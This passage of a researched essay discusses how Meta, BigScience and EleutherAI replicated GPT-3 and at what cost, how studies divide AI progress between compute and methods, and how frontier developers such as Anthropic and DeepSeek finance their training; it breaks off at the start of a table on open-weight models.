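Rethink Priorities was 85 percent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, working alone or with academics or a state. No university, independent group or government laboratory had built one alone.

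### The falling price and the value of experience

Copying GPT-3 was much cheaper than making it. Rethink Priorities estimates that computing for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for its copy, OPT. With experiments and failed runs included, the estimates rise to $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT. GPT-3's core team had about 25 people, and OPT's had about 11. The cost estimates for GPT-3 are very uncertain, with a range of $15 million to $130 million for the whole project, but they fit the "tens of millions" that Big Technology reported.

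Better chips account for much of the drop. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 and Meta used its successor, the A100. Each of Meta's GPUs did up to 147 trillion useful operations a second, about six times the speed that Patterson's team reported for GPT-3. So even a company that believed in scaling had a sensible reason to wait, though that doesn't show that any company waited for this reason.

The study found that limited access to computing power slowed imitators most, followed by the difficulty of finding people who could train a model this large. Text and ideas were minor obstacles, since collecting GPT-3's raw text would have cost about $660,000 and most of the necessary methods were public. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped imitators most, ahead of donated computing and free software for large training runs. Cottier adds that excitement took off when people began posting examples of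 GPT-3's output on Twitter, some time after the paper appeared.

Experience and money can partly replace each other. An expert team wastes less computing, and a team with more money can afford more mistakes. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

cost = Q × p × K × D ÷ U.

Q is the number of operations in the final run, and p is the list price of one operation on a rented chip at full speed. K allows for experiments and failed runs. D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, and U is the fraction of the chip's top speed that its software achieves. For GPT-3's operations on A100s, Q × p comes to about $0.82 million. A leading laboratory with its own machines might manage K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, while a less experienced team that rents its chips might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3. Their costs would be

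$0.82 million × 2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5 ≈ $1.0 million,

$0.82 million × 5 × 0.63 ÷ 0.3 ≈ $8.6 million.

These inputs are rough guesses, but they give an idea of what know-how was worth. Cheaper machines explain a factor of about two in the difference, and fewer failures and faster software a factor of about four.

Rethink Priorities also estimates that, with $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven laboratories had the skill and hardware to replicate GPT-3 in 2022. With $10 million, about four people would have been enough if they had two years of full-time experience between them with models of at least a billion parameters. On these estimates, know-how was valuable but not especially rare, and a rich company could make up for a lack of it by spending more.

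### Meta's training logbook

Meta released OPT with a 114-page logbook of its training. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote that earlier publications had generally left out such details. The logbook is the best public record of what a team still had to learn for itself after reading the GPT-3 paper.

Susan Zhang, one of the engineers, described the project in a talk that Teague (2022) summarised in *Has It Trained Yet?*. Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 GPUs for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days without interruptions, which left two months for preparation.

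They spent the first month on about ten false starts. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes based on the logbook, explains that a bug in the code for splitting the network among GPUs had made some early runs worthless. Small trial runs also exposed serious problems with the training text. In one case it contained stray backslashes, and the model was lowering its loss by learning to predict them.

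Full-scale training ran from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, according to *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the project. Machines kept failing. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. The team replaced over 100 machines. For a manual restart, engineers ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed training from the last saved copy of the model.

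All this made the work take almost twice as long as planned. According to the logbook, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. At that rate, 33 days of uninterrupted training would have cost about $2 million, and keeping the machines for all 63 days about $3.8 million.

Engineers found divergences harder to explain. In a divergence, the loss suddenly rises and the model starts to forget what it has learned. Meta responded by returning to an earlier saved copy, lowering the learning rate and trying again. It had planned a peak rate of 0.00012, twice what OpenAI had published for GPT-3, and had to reduce it repeatedly. It also tried a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, but progress soon stalled and the team switched back.

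Many of the divergences were linked to how the computers stored numbers. Meta used a 16-bit format called float16, which rounds very small numbers to zero and cannot hold very large ones. To keep small adjustments from being rounded to zero, the training program multiplied the loss by a large factor before calculating them, then divided them by the same factor. If the numbers became too large, the program lowered the factor. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the factor tended to fall sharply towards zero when the loss diverged, so they restarted training from points before that fall.

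OpenAI had experimented with this technique, loss scaling, for GPT-3, but its paper does not describe the results. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, avoids most of the trouble because it covers the same range as 32-bit numbers, though with fewer digits. Meta's A100s supported it, and Google researchers had described it publicly in 2019. According to Teague, Zhang called the failure to use it an oversight.

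The information was public, but the team did not know how much it mattered, and that kind of know-how is hard to get from reading. Zhang also said that many of the problems were hard to reproduce in smaller models, so Meta could not have found them all in smaller trial runs. But a version with 66 billion parameters was even less stable than the full model, so size was not the whole explanation.

### Whether OPT matched GPT-3

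Zhang and colleagues tested OPT on 16 standard language tasks. Without examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of them and did worse on three. On the others, results for both model families varied erratically with model size. The team left two tests out of its averages because one model or the other seemed to have an advantage on them.

The results are less clear for few-shot learning, GPT-3's most important new ability. The paper describes the two models' averages as similar in its main text, but says in a graph caption that OPT lags behind. OPT also tended to repeat itself and get stuck in loops, and it produced toxic text more often than GPT-3.

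Rethink Priorities counted OPT as a successful replication because its scores were within about 2 percent of GPT-3's. People who had used both models objected that OPT was much worse in practice. The study's author later conceded he would probably no longer call it a success. The users' comparison wasn't entirely fair, since by 2022 OpenAI had improved the public version of GPT-3.

The training text may explain part of any gap. Meta had only about 180 billion tokens, so it trained the model on much of the text more than once, and a large share came from unmoderated Reddit discussions. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Google's PaLM did better than other models of its size mainly because its text was better and more varied. Meta had matched GPT-3's parameters and compute, but choosing good text also takes skill, and OpenAI may still have been better at it.

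### A public supercomputer in France

BLOOM came from BigScience, a collaboration for which more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, organised it with French researchers. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) write in *BLOOM* that the project started after two French public bodies granted it time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Cottier values the grant at €3 million, a sum that few academics could have raised.

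The final run went surprisingly smoothly. It took about three and a half months on 384 A100s, and one or two GPUs failed each week. The team kept 32 spare GPUs ready and saved the model every three hours, so these failures caused little delay. The loss jumped only once, and the model quickly recovered.

Le Scao and colleagues report 1.08 million hours of computing for 366 billion tokens, or about 3,000 hours per billion tokens. If Meta kept its 992 GPUs throughout the 56 days that Zhang gives for OPT's training, it used

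992 × 56 × 24 ÷ 300 ≈ 4,400 hours per billion tokens.

An open collaboration run largely by volunteers and academics had therefore trained a model of the same size using about a third less GPU time per token than one of the world's richest technology companies did.

Before BLOOM, BigScience tried to train a model with 104 billion parameters on older V100s in float16, but those runs diverged beyond recovery. For BLOOM it moved to A100s and bfloat16, which solved the problem. It also added a normalisation step at the start of the network, although its own experiments showed that this slightly reduced performance. The team estimated that the final run caused only 37 percent of the project's carbon emissions and that most of the rest came from earlier trials and tests. That suggests that K, the allowance for experiments and failures, was about 2.7.

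BLOOM differed from GPT-3 in its training text, which covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages and was only 30 percent English. With one example in the prompt, it matched or beat OPT on the English tests in which Le Scao and colleagues compared them, but on most of these tests both models' average scores were close to guessing. BLOOM shows that people outside the big companies could train a model of GPT-3's size once they had a suitable computer, but these results don't show that it performed as well as GPT-3.

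### EleutherAI and the limits of conviction

EleutherAI had conviction from the start. Volunteers formed it online in July 2020, within two months of the GPT-3 paper, to build an open version of the model. One of them, Connor Leahy, had tried to replicate GPT-2 on his own.

Google gave EleutherAI free time on its chips, but not enough to train GPT-3. CoreWeave, which was then starting a cloud business, later provided GPUs for free. Cottier reports that the company wanted to test its hardware and learn what customers would need to train large language models on it. EleutherAI used these GPUs to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which it released in February 2022, 20 months after GPT-3. The model had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and took less than a third of the compute to train.

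A month later, DeepMind published its finding that developers should train smaller models on more text. Rethink Priorities used it to estimate that matching GPT-3 would take a third of the original compute, which was almost within EleutherAI's reach. But Epoch AI later corrected DeepMind's formula, which raises that share to about 60 percent, so EleutherAI would still have fallen well short.

EleutherAI's work did help organisations with more money. Meta trained OPT partly on the Pile, a large text collection that EleutherAI had assembled, and BigScience tested BLOOM with software based on EleutherAI's. Both projects also used Nvidia's free Megatron-LM code. Cottier reports that Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who had copied GPT-2 in 2019, thought a high-school student with this code and enough money could train a model like GPT-2. Meta's logbook suggests that GPT-3 would have been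 harder, but he was right that free software had removed much of the work. Sid Black, who did much of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, found the available tools frustrating but was glad to have them.

### What held each follower back

Most of Meta's delay came before it started the project. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days, including training, and that another four months passed before the paper came out. That leaves about 16 of the 23 months before the project began. Meta had not yet tried to train the model during those months, so crashed machines and diverging losses cannot explain most of the delay.

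Meta was also pursuing scale during those months. Its researchers had trained dense models with up to 13 billion parameters and sparse ones with up to 1.1 trillion. Like Google, Meta apparently believed that bigger models were worth having but hoped to avoid the full cost of training a dense one. That was a reasonable research strategy, but it meant Meta did not bet on a very large dense model, which OpenAI had already shown to be a good bet.

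An earlier attempt would also have been harder. In the summer of 2020 Meta would probably have needed thousands of V100s. Nvidia did not publish its detailed guide to training on thousands of GPUs until April 2021, and Cottier thinks Nvidia's researchers had to spend time working out things that OpenAI had kept to itself. Meta's engineers needed only a few months, but they benefited from a year of other people's work.

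Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that DeepMind colleagues who later worked on Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". DeepMind's work therefore began before GPT-3, and the seven months from GPT-3 to the finished model cover only part of it. GPT-3 seems to have given more influence to people there who already believed in scaling.

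Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, though he thinks it could be anywhere from one to 18 months. He also estimates, based on earlier trends in training compute and a researcher's opinion, that GPT-3 arrived 11 months sooner than experts would have expected. He attributes this mainly to OpenAI's willingness to spend.

The delays had different causes. The rich companies were slow mainly because they chose other projects, and EleutherAI was slow because it could not get enough chips. BigScience had a grant and many willing people, but it first had to learn from failed runs. The followers seem to have spent months of work and millions of dollars acquiring know-how. None of these cases shows that a lack of know-how kept out an organisation with enough computing power for long.

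Much of that know-how is now public. *Resources* (2024) lists public training logbooks, including those for OPT and BLOOM, and recommends them as some of the best material on unstable training. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) teaches supercomputer users how to handle machine failures, save a model's progress and restart automatically. But some of this knowledge goes out of date with each new chip. Meta's engineers were surprised to find that the best settings apparently differed between the V100 and the A100, so even a team that had mastered GPT-3's hardware would have had something to learn.

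## Estimates of how much progress came from compute and how much from methods

Money, methods and know-how all mattered to GPT-3 and its followers, but the history of these models doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing hundreds of language models. Most have found that growth in compute explains more of the improvement than better methods do, which seems to support the view that OpenAI won by spending. Later experiments make this less clear, because they found that the most important methods helped more in larger training runs.

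### Better methods as a multiplier on compute

The estimates treat a better method as extra compute. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, a laboratory that adopts it gains as much as it would by doubling its compute. Researchers call this factor of two the method's compute-equivalent gain, and they multiply it by the actual compute to get "effective compute".

The simplest way to track such gains is to fix a level of performance and see how little compute later models need to reach it, but the result depends heavily on the level chosen. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy and every 0.7 months for 88 percent. They preferred to fit one formula to all the models at once.

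Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for language, in the first large study of its kind. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank. They started from the formula in DeepMind's Chinchilla study, in which loss falls as the parameters (N) and training tokens (D) increase, and added the date:

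L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β.

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods stretch parameters and data. The team estimated these rates and the other constants from the scores. Its central estimates work out at a = 0.06 and b = 0.036 ÷ 0.040 = 0.90. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up, and effective compute grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year on the same machines. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every

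ln 2 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.72 years, or about 8.7 months.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (the median estimate, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months). By their extrapolation, better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000 times, while actual compute grew about a million times.

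### Dividing the credit

The fitted formula also predicts the loss of models that nobody built, such as one that combines old methods with a modern amount of compute. Ho and colleagues applied the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, to these predictions.

Suppose that a small, old-fashioned model scores 10 on some test and a large, modern one scores 60. Suppose also that the old method would score 30 with the large budget, and the new method would score 20 with the small one. If the budget grows first, compute adds 20 points and the method then adds 30. If the method changes first, it adds 10 points and compute then adds 40. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

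compute: (20 + 40) ÷ 2 = 30 points,

method: (10 + 30) ÷ 2 = 20 points.

The rule gives compute 60 percent of the credit. Compute alone would have added only 20 points, and the new method alone only 10. The other 20 points appear only when a laboratory has both, and the rule splits them equally between compute and the method.

Ho and colleagues compared pairs of real models and concluded that scaling accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the fall in perplexity between them.

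| From | To | More parameters and data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the leading kind of recurrent network before the transformer.

### Why the ranges are wide

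The estimate ranges from 60 to 95 percent, mostly depending on which models the team compared. The share attributed to methods is larger for the years when researchers were still changing the basic network and budgets were small.

The estimate for the transformer is uncertain for a different reason. Ho and colleagues put its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 45.7. They found that the transformer lowered loss by 4.6 percent, give or take a couple of points. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a small uncertainty in loss becomes a large one in compute. Bigger budgets and better methods also tended to arrive in the same years, so it is hard to tell from the data what either would have done alone.

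A more serious problem is that laboratories choose their budgets partly according to how good their methods are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that this can bias the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the formula overstates the contribution of data and understates that of methods. If they use less data because they are already ahead, it overstates the contribution of methods. Whitfill pointed out that Ho's team had estimated β at 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. With 0.37 in the calculation above, b falls from 0.90 to 0.10, so progress in methods would be about one-ninth as fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two figures could differ for many other reasons. But one of Ho's team, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver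 of AI progress*, accepted that it was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

That essay estimates current progress at about 10-fold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that estimates still differ by a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three well-known estimates that all give a halving time of six to eight months, but it argues that they have quite different explanations, and one of them measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

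### Experiments on old and new methods

Gains of 22,000 times should be detectable when researchers put old methods back into a modern model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They changed one component at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

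Most of the gains were small. Moving the normalisation step to the start of each sub-block, as OpenAI did in GPT-2, gave a gain of a factor of 1.87. A modern optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67, and a newer way of representing token positions gave 1.44. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5 percent. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four newer components gives a factor of 3.55, but when the team replaced all four together, the difference was only 1.33. Even with generous allowances for improvements the team did not test, such as better text, the total gain at this scale was less than a factor of 100.

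The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size and found most of the missing progress. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. A transformer with older components improved with size at nearly the same rate as the modern one, so the later refinements gave roughly the same gain at every size.

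Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with transformers was worth a factor of 352. Replacing Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data with DeepMind's was worth 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Together these make about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the team compared their logarithms:

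ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln 3,360 ≈ 7.2 ÷ 8.1 ≈ 88 percent.

So two changes account for 88 percent of the extrapolated progress, and the transformer alone for 72 percent.

The total is much less certain than this calculation suggests. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, and Epoch AI points out that the team extrapolated the results over about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's rates of improvement by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, although the two big changes still accounted for most of it. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to scale up transformers but not LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might perform better. But they tested both networks on passages of only 128 tokens. Kaplan's team had found that recurrent networks fall behind on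 the later tokens of a passage, so longer passages would probably have favoured the transformer more.

The figure for the second change looks too high for GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues assumed developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and they used DeepMind's original loss formula, which Epoch AI has since corrected. Their method implies that, at GPT-3's compute, the better rule would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 11. The corrected formula, applied to the model OpenAI actually built, gives a factor of only about 1.7.

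### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

Ho's table has no entry for GPT-1. The closest model in it is Baevski and Auli's 2018 transformer, which dates from about the same time and also predicted text from left to right. Ho attributes 93 percent of the progress between that model and GPT-3 to scaling and 7 percent to methods.

Ho's average rate gives methods a somewhat larger share. A halving time of 8.4 months implies a sevenfold gain over the roughly two years between GPT-1 and GPT-3. Compute grew more than 1,500-fold, because the number of parameters grew that much and GPT-3 was also trained on much more text. Methods therefore contributed at most about a fifth of the progress on a logarithmic scale. This estimate is rough, because Ho and colleagues warn that their approach cannot reliably measure progress over such short periods.

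Neither of the two big changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified happened between GPT-1 and GPT-3. GPT-1 was already a transformer, and DeepMind corrected Kaplan's rule two years after GPT-3. OpenAI's changes to the network in between, such as moving the normalisation step, were the kind that Gundlach and colleagues found to be worth a factor of two at most.

But OpenAI got more out of the transformer as it scaled up. In Gundlach's experiments, the reducible part of the loss (the part that more training can remove) fell as C^−0.089 for the older kind of transformer and as C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute. To keep up with a transformer, an LSTM's compute must therefore grow as C^(0.089 ÷ 0.067), or C^1.33. Its disadvantage grows as C^0.33, which means that it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. For an increase of 1,500 times, that is

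1,500^0.33 ≈ 11.

If the curves hold that far, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was at least 11 times larger for GPT-3 than for GPT-1, although OpenAI had hardly changed the design. Measured against LSTMs, this would look like rapid progress in methods, but it came from an increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that much of the progress in Ho's estimate is of this kind.

These estimates also count the hardest technical work on GPT-3, the software that lets thousands of GPUs train one network, as scaling. OpenAI could not have used the compute it was paying for without that software, but the software does not reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given loss, so it adds nothing to the measured gain from methods.

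### How much of "method" is better text

Ho's formula cannot distinguish a better network from better training text, because both let a model learn more from the same number of tokens. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better text mattered more.

Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They started with GPT-2's recipe and an open copy of its WebText dataset, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best of the newer text was worth a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipes a factor of 3.7. The Pile, which Meta later used in training OPT, did much worse than the WebText copy. That fits the suspicion that OpenAI was better at choosing text, though the tests favour ordinary English prose over the Pile's patents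 and legal opinions.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think it mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable, since it kept big networks stable and fit them into memory. Their own models also used about 30,000 times less training compute than GPT-3, and careful filtering may matter less for a large network, which has the capacity to learn from poor text as well.

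### Whether leading developers have a secret sauce

If OpenAI won through private techniques, its models should score higher than expected from their compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looks for such advantages in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, depended on its compute, release date and developer.

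At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model at the end of the period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used about 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start, Meta's Llama 2 70B. Methods that spread through the whole field were worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the same period.

Private techniques mattered more for smaller models. Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. Even within a single company, the most efficient tenth of models were at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers was about tenfold, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no advantage.

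Some of this secret sauce may be compute that the study did not count. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on text generated by other models, and Epoch AI notes that such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train those other models. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates for many of the largest closed models, but scaling still dominated when they left those models out. They excluded reasoning models, which do much of their computing while answering, so their result may not hold for the newest systems. Whitfill's objection also applies here, because a developer with better techniques may choose to spend more.

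### Why a clean division misleads

A Shapley value always divides the credit for a gain, even when there is no good way to divide it. Suppose a new method gains nothing on a small computer and an old method gains nothing from a large one, but the new method on the large computer gains 50 points. The Shapley value credits 25 points to the method and 25 to the computer. Removing either would lose all 50, so the equal split doesn't show which was harder to get.

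Economists call inputs like these complements, because each is worth more when there is more of the other. Gundlach's results suggest that compute and the transformer were complements, though less extreme ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* used figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper to show that the measured rate of progress from methods depends on how much compute is used. The gain from methods doubled about every 7 months with compute budgets growing as they did, but about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of the gain at fixed compute came from the transformer.

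Forethought also cites newer studies in which sparse networks gain more at larger scales. If these studies are right, the value of Google's 2020 work on such networks also depended on the budget available.

The standard models assume that a method brings the same gain at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) acknowledges this and calls for measurements at several scales to test the assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated progress from benchmark scores, but had too few models of different sizes to test it.

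In 2019, OpenAI clearly had more to gain from spending on compute than from improving its methods. The transformer was already freely available, and another typical refinement would have halved the compute needed at best, whereas OpenAI could increase its compute several hundred times. But the spending worked as well as it did because of the transformer, which Google had invented. According to Gundlach's curves, a laboratory that made the same bet with LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times as much compute for the same result.

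Spending can also help a laboratory find ideas. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers with small budgets are likely to drop it. On LAMBADA, for example, few-shot learning, which puts worked examples in the prompt, hurt the smallest version of GPT-3 but helped larger ones. Forethought adds that on a large enough computer, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, so discovering the transformer would take less insight.

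## Who can afford a frontier model now

In 2020, OpenAI could act on its belief in scaling for tens of millions of dollars. The companies that build the best models now spend billions of dollars a year on computing. But matching an older model keeps getting cheaper, so a developer needs less money to compete if it is willing to be further behind the leaders.

### What the leaders spend

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive training run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4's in 2023. The underlying estimates come from the research group Epoch AI and include hardware costs only for the part of the chips' life that the run uses. For a three-month run on chips that last four years, the estimate includes one-sixteenth of their price, but someone has to buy all the chips before the run can start.

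The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, basic research, unreleased models and generating training text.

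Total spending on computing has grown even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about $4.5 million an hour, roughly what Lambda estimated for GPT-3's entire training run. The total includes running models for customers, so it is not the cost of building a model. But a company without customers would need another source of money for research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

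A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to run. At that upfront cost, the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 would pay for about 26 megawatts. The largest AI data centre in operation, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026.

Microsoft's spending shows how much the bet has grown. Michael Wetter, its head of corporate development, testified in May 2026 that the company's total spending related to OpenAI was "upwards of $100 billion", GeekWire reports. That includes data centres, the cost of hosting OpenAI's models and $13 billion of investment commitments. Wetter put direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion up to March 2025. The Information, a technology news site, counted more than $30 billion in revenue between 2023 and 2025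 by including server rentals and sales of Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

The 2019 investment was only about 1 percent of the $100 billion Microsoft eventually spent. Microsoft committed most of that money after GPT-3 and ChatGPT had shown that the models worked and that people would pay for them, so the total is poor evidence of early conviction.

### Anthropic: from know-how to capital

Anthropic is the clearest case of people turning experience with GPT-3 into money. Amodei, who had led the project, left OpenAI in December 2020 with Clark, his sister Daniela, the researcher Chris Olah and a handful of others. They had argued at length with OpenAI's leaders over how to run the company and release its models. Anthropic had 15 to 20 employees in its early days.

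Amodei told investors that Anthropic had the talent to build cutting-edge models at a tenth of the cost, according to Big Technology. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive and one of Anthropic's first investors, said he had "essentially no data" about revenue, market or product and had to decide based on the people. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX reportedly paid $500 million for 13.56 percent of the company, which implies a value of about $3.7 billion. By mid-2025 Amodei had raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google.

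These investors were paying for know-how, which suggests that they thought it was scarce. But Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, and by late 2026 it had reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Efficiency helped Anthropic start competing with OpenAI, but it then needed almost as much computing as OpenAI did.

Borrowing paid for much of the expansion. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing in the United States in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent.

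Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest part of the protected debt but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not protect. Broadcom's promise lowered the rate by at most 2.75 percentage points, because the higher rate also reflects that the unprotected lenders are repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the company renting them fails to pay.

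In 2019 OpenAI struggled to find any backer but Microsoft, whereas banks, insurers and credit funds now lend to Anthropic at ordinary commercial rates. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. That may be true for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. A new laboratory would not have that income, and in most cases no large supplier would guarantee its debts.

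Even very rich companies can spend the money without much success. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (spring 2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend at this level and judges that three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, have got too little for it. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built two huge data centres in record time but had so little use for one that it handed the site to Anthropic. The essay now looks too harsh on Google, whose Gemini 4 is among the strongest public models. Meta and xAI are better evidence that capital alone is not enough to reach the frontier.

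### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, is the usual example of a cheap way in. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, it said that training the model had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. It assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2.788 million hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million.

The model has 671 billion parameters but is sparse, like Google's GShard, and uses only 37 billion of them on each token. It read 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was

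6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about ten times as much as GPT-3, for a price close to Lambda's estimate of $4.6 million. DeepSeek's figure is plausible, and the company explained its calculation, but many people took it for the cost of developing the model. The figure excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek said explicitly, earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. In the frontier models that Epoch AI studied in 2024, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs.

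Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the full cost, but two other Chinese companies give an idea of it. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's spending on research computing and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. If DeepSeek's share was somewhere between the highest and the lowest of these, its total for computing was between

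$5.6 million ÷ 0.226 ≈ $25 million and $5.6 million ÷ 0.096 ≈ $58 million.

So the computing used to develop V3 may have cost about as much as the GPT-3 project's, which Rethink Priorities put at $49 million. That is little for a model near the frontier, though far more than $5.6 million.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason through a problem before answering. It came close to OpenAI's o1, the first such reasoning model, on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. DeepSeek's engineers deserve credit for much of that reduction, since they developed a new way of handling attention and a method of training models to reason that takes less compute. But they also knew that reasoning models worked, because OpenAI had released one.

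A follower that can skip failed ideas should spend more of its budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Followers evidently still have to run many experiments.

### How far behind cheap models are

The cost of a given level of model performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which measured it on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Estimates vary a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

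The newest abilities have become more expensive over the same period. Second Thoughts reports that its author pays $200 a month each to Anthropic and OpenAI. He expects the same abilities to cost $20 a month in a year, but he also expects to spend more by then because he will want the latest ones. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that businesses' total spending also keeps rising, because use is growing faster than unit costs are falling.

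Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fall between the two. A developer can adapt one without paying for the original training. They have stayed close to the frontier:

| Comparison | Gap | Period |
|---|---|---|
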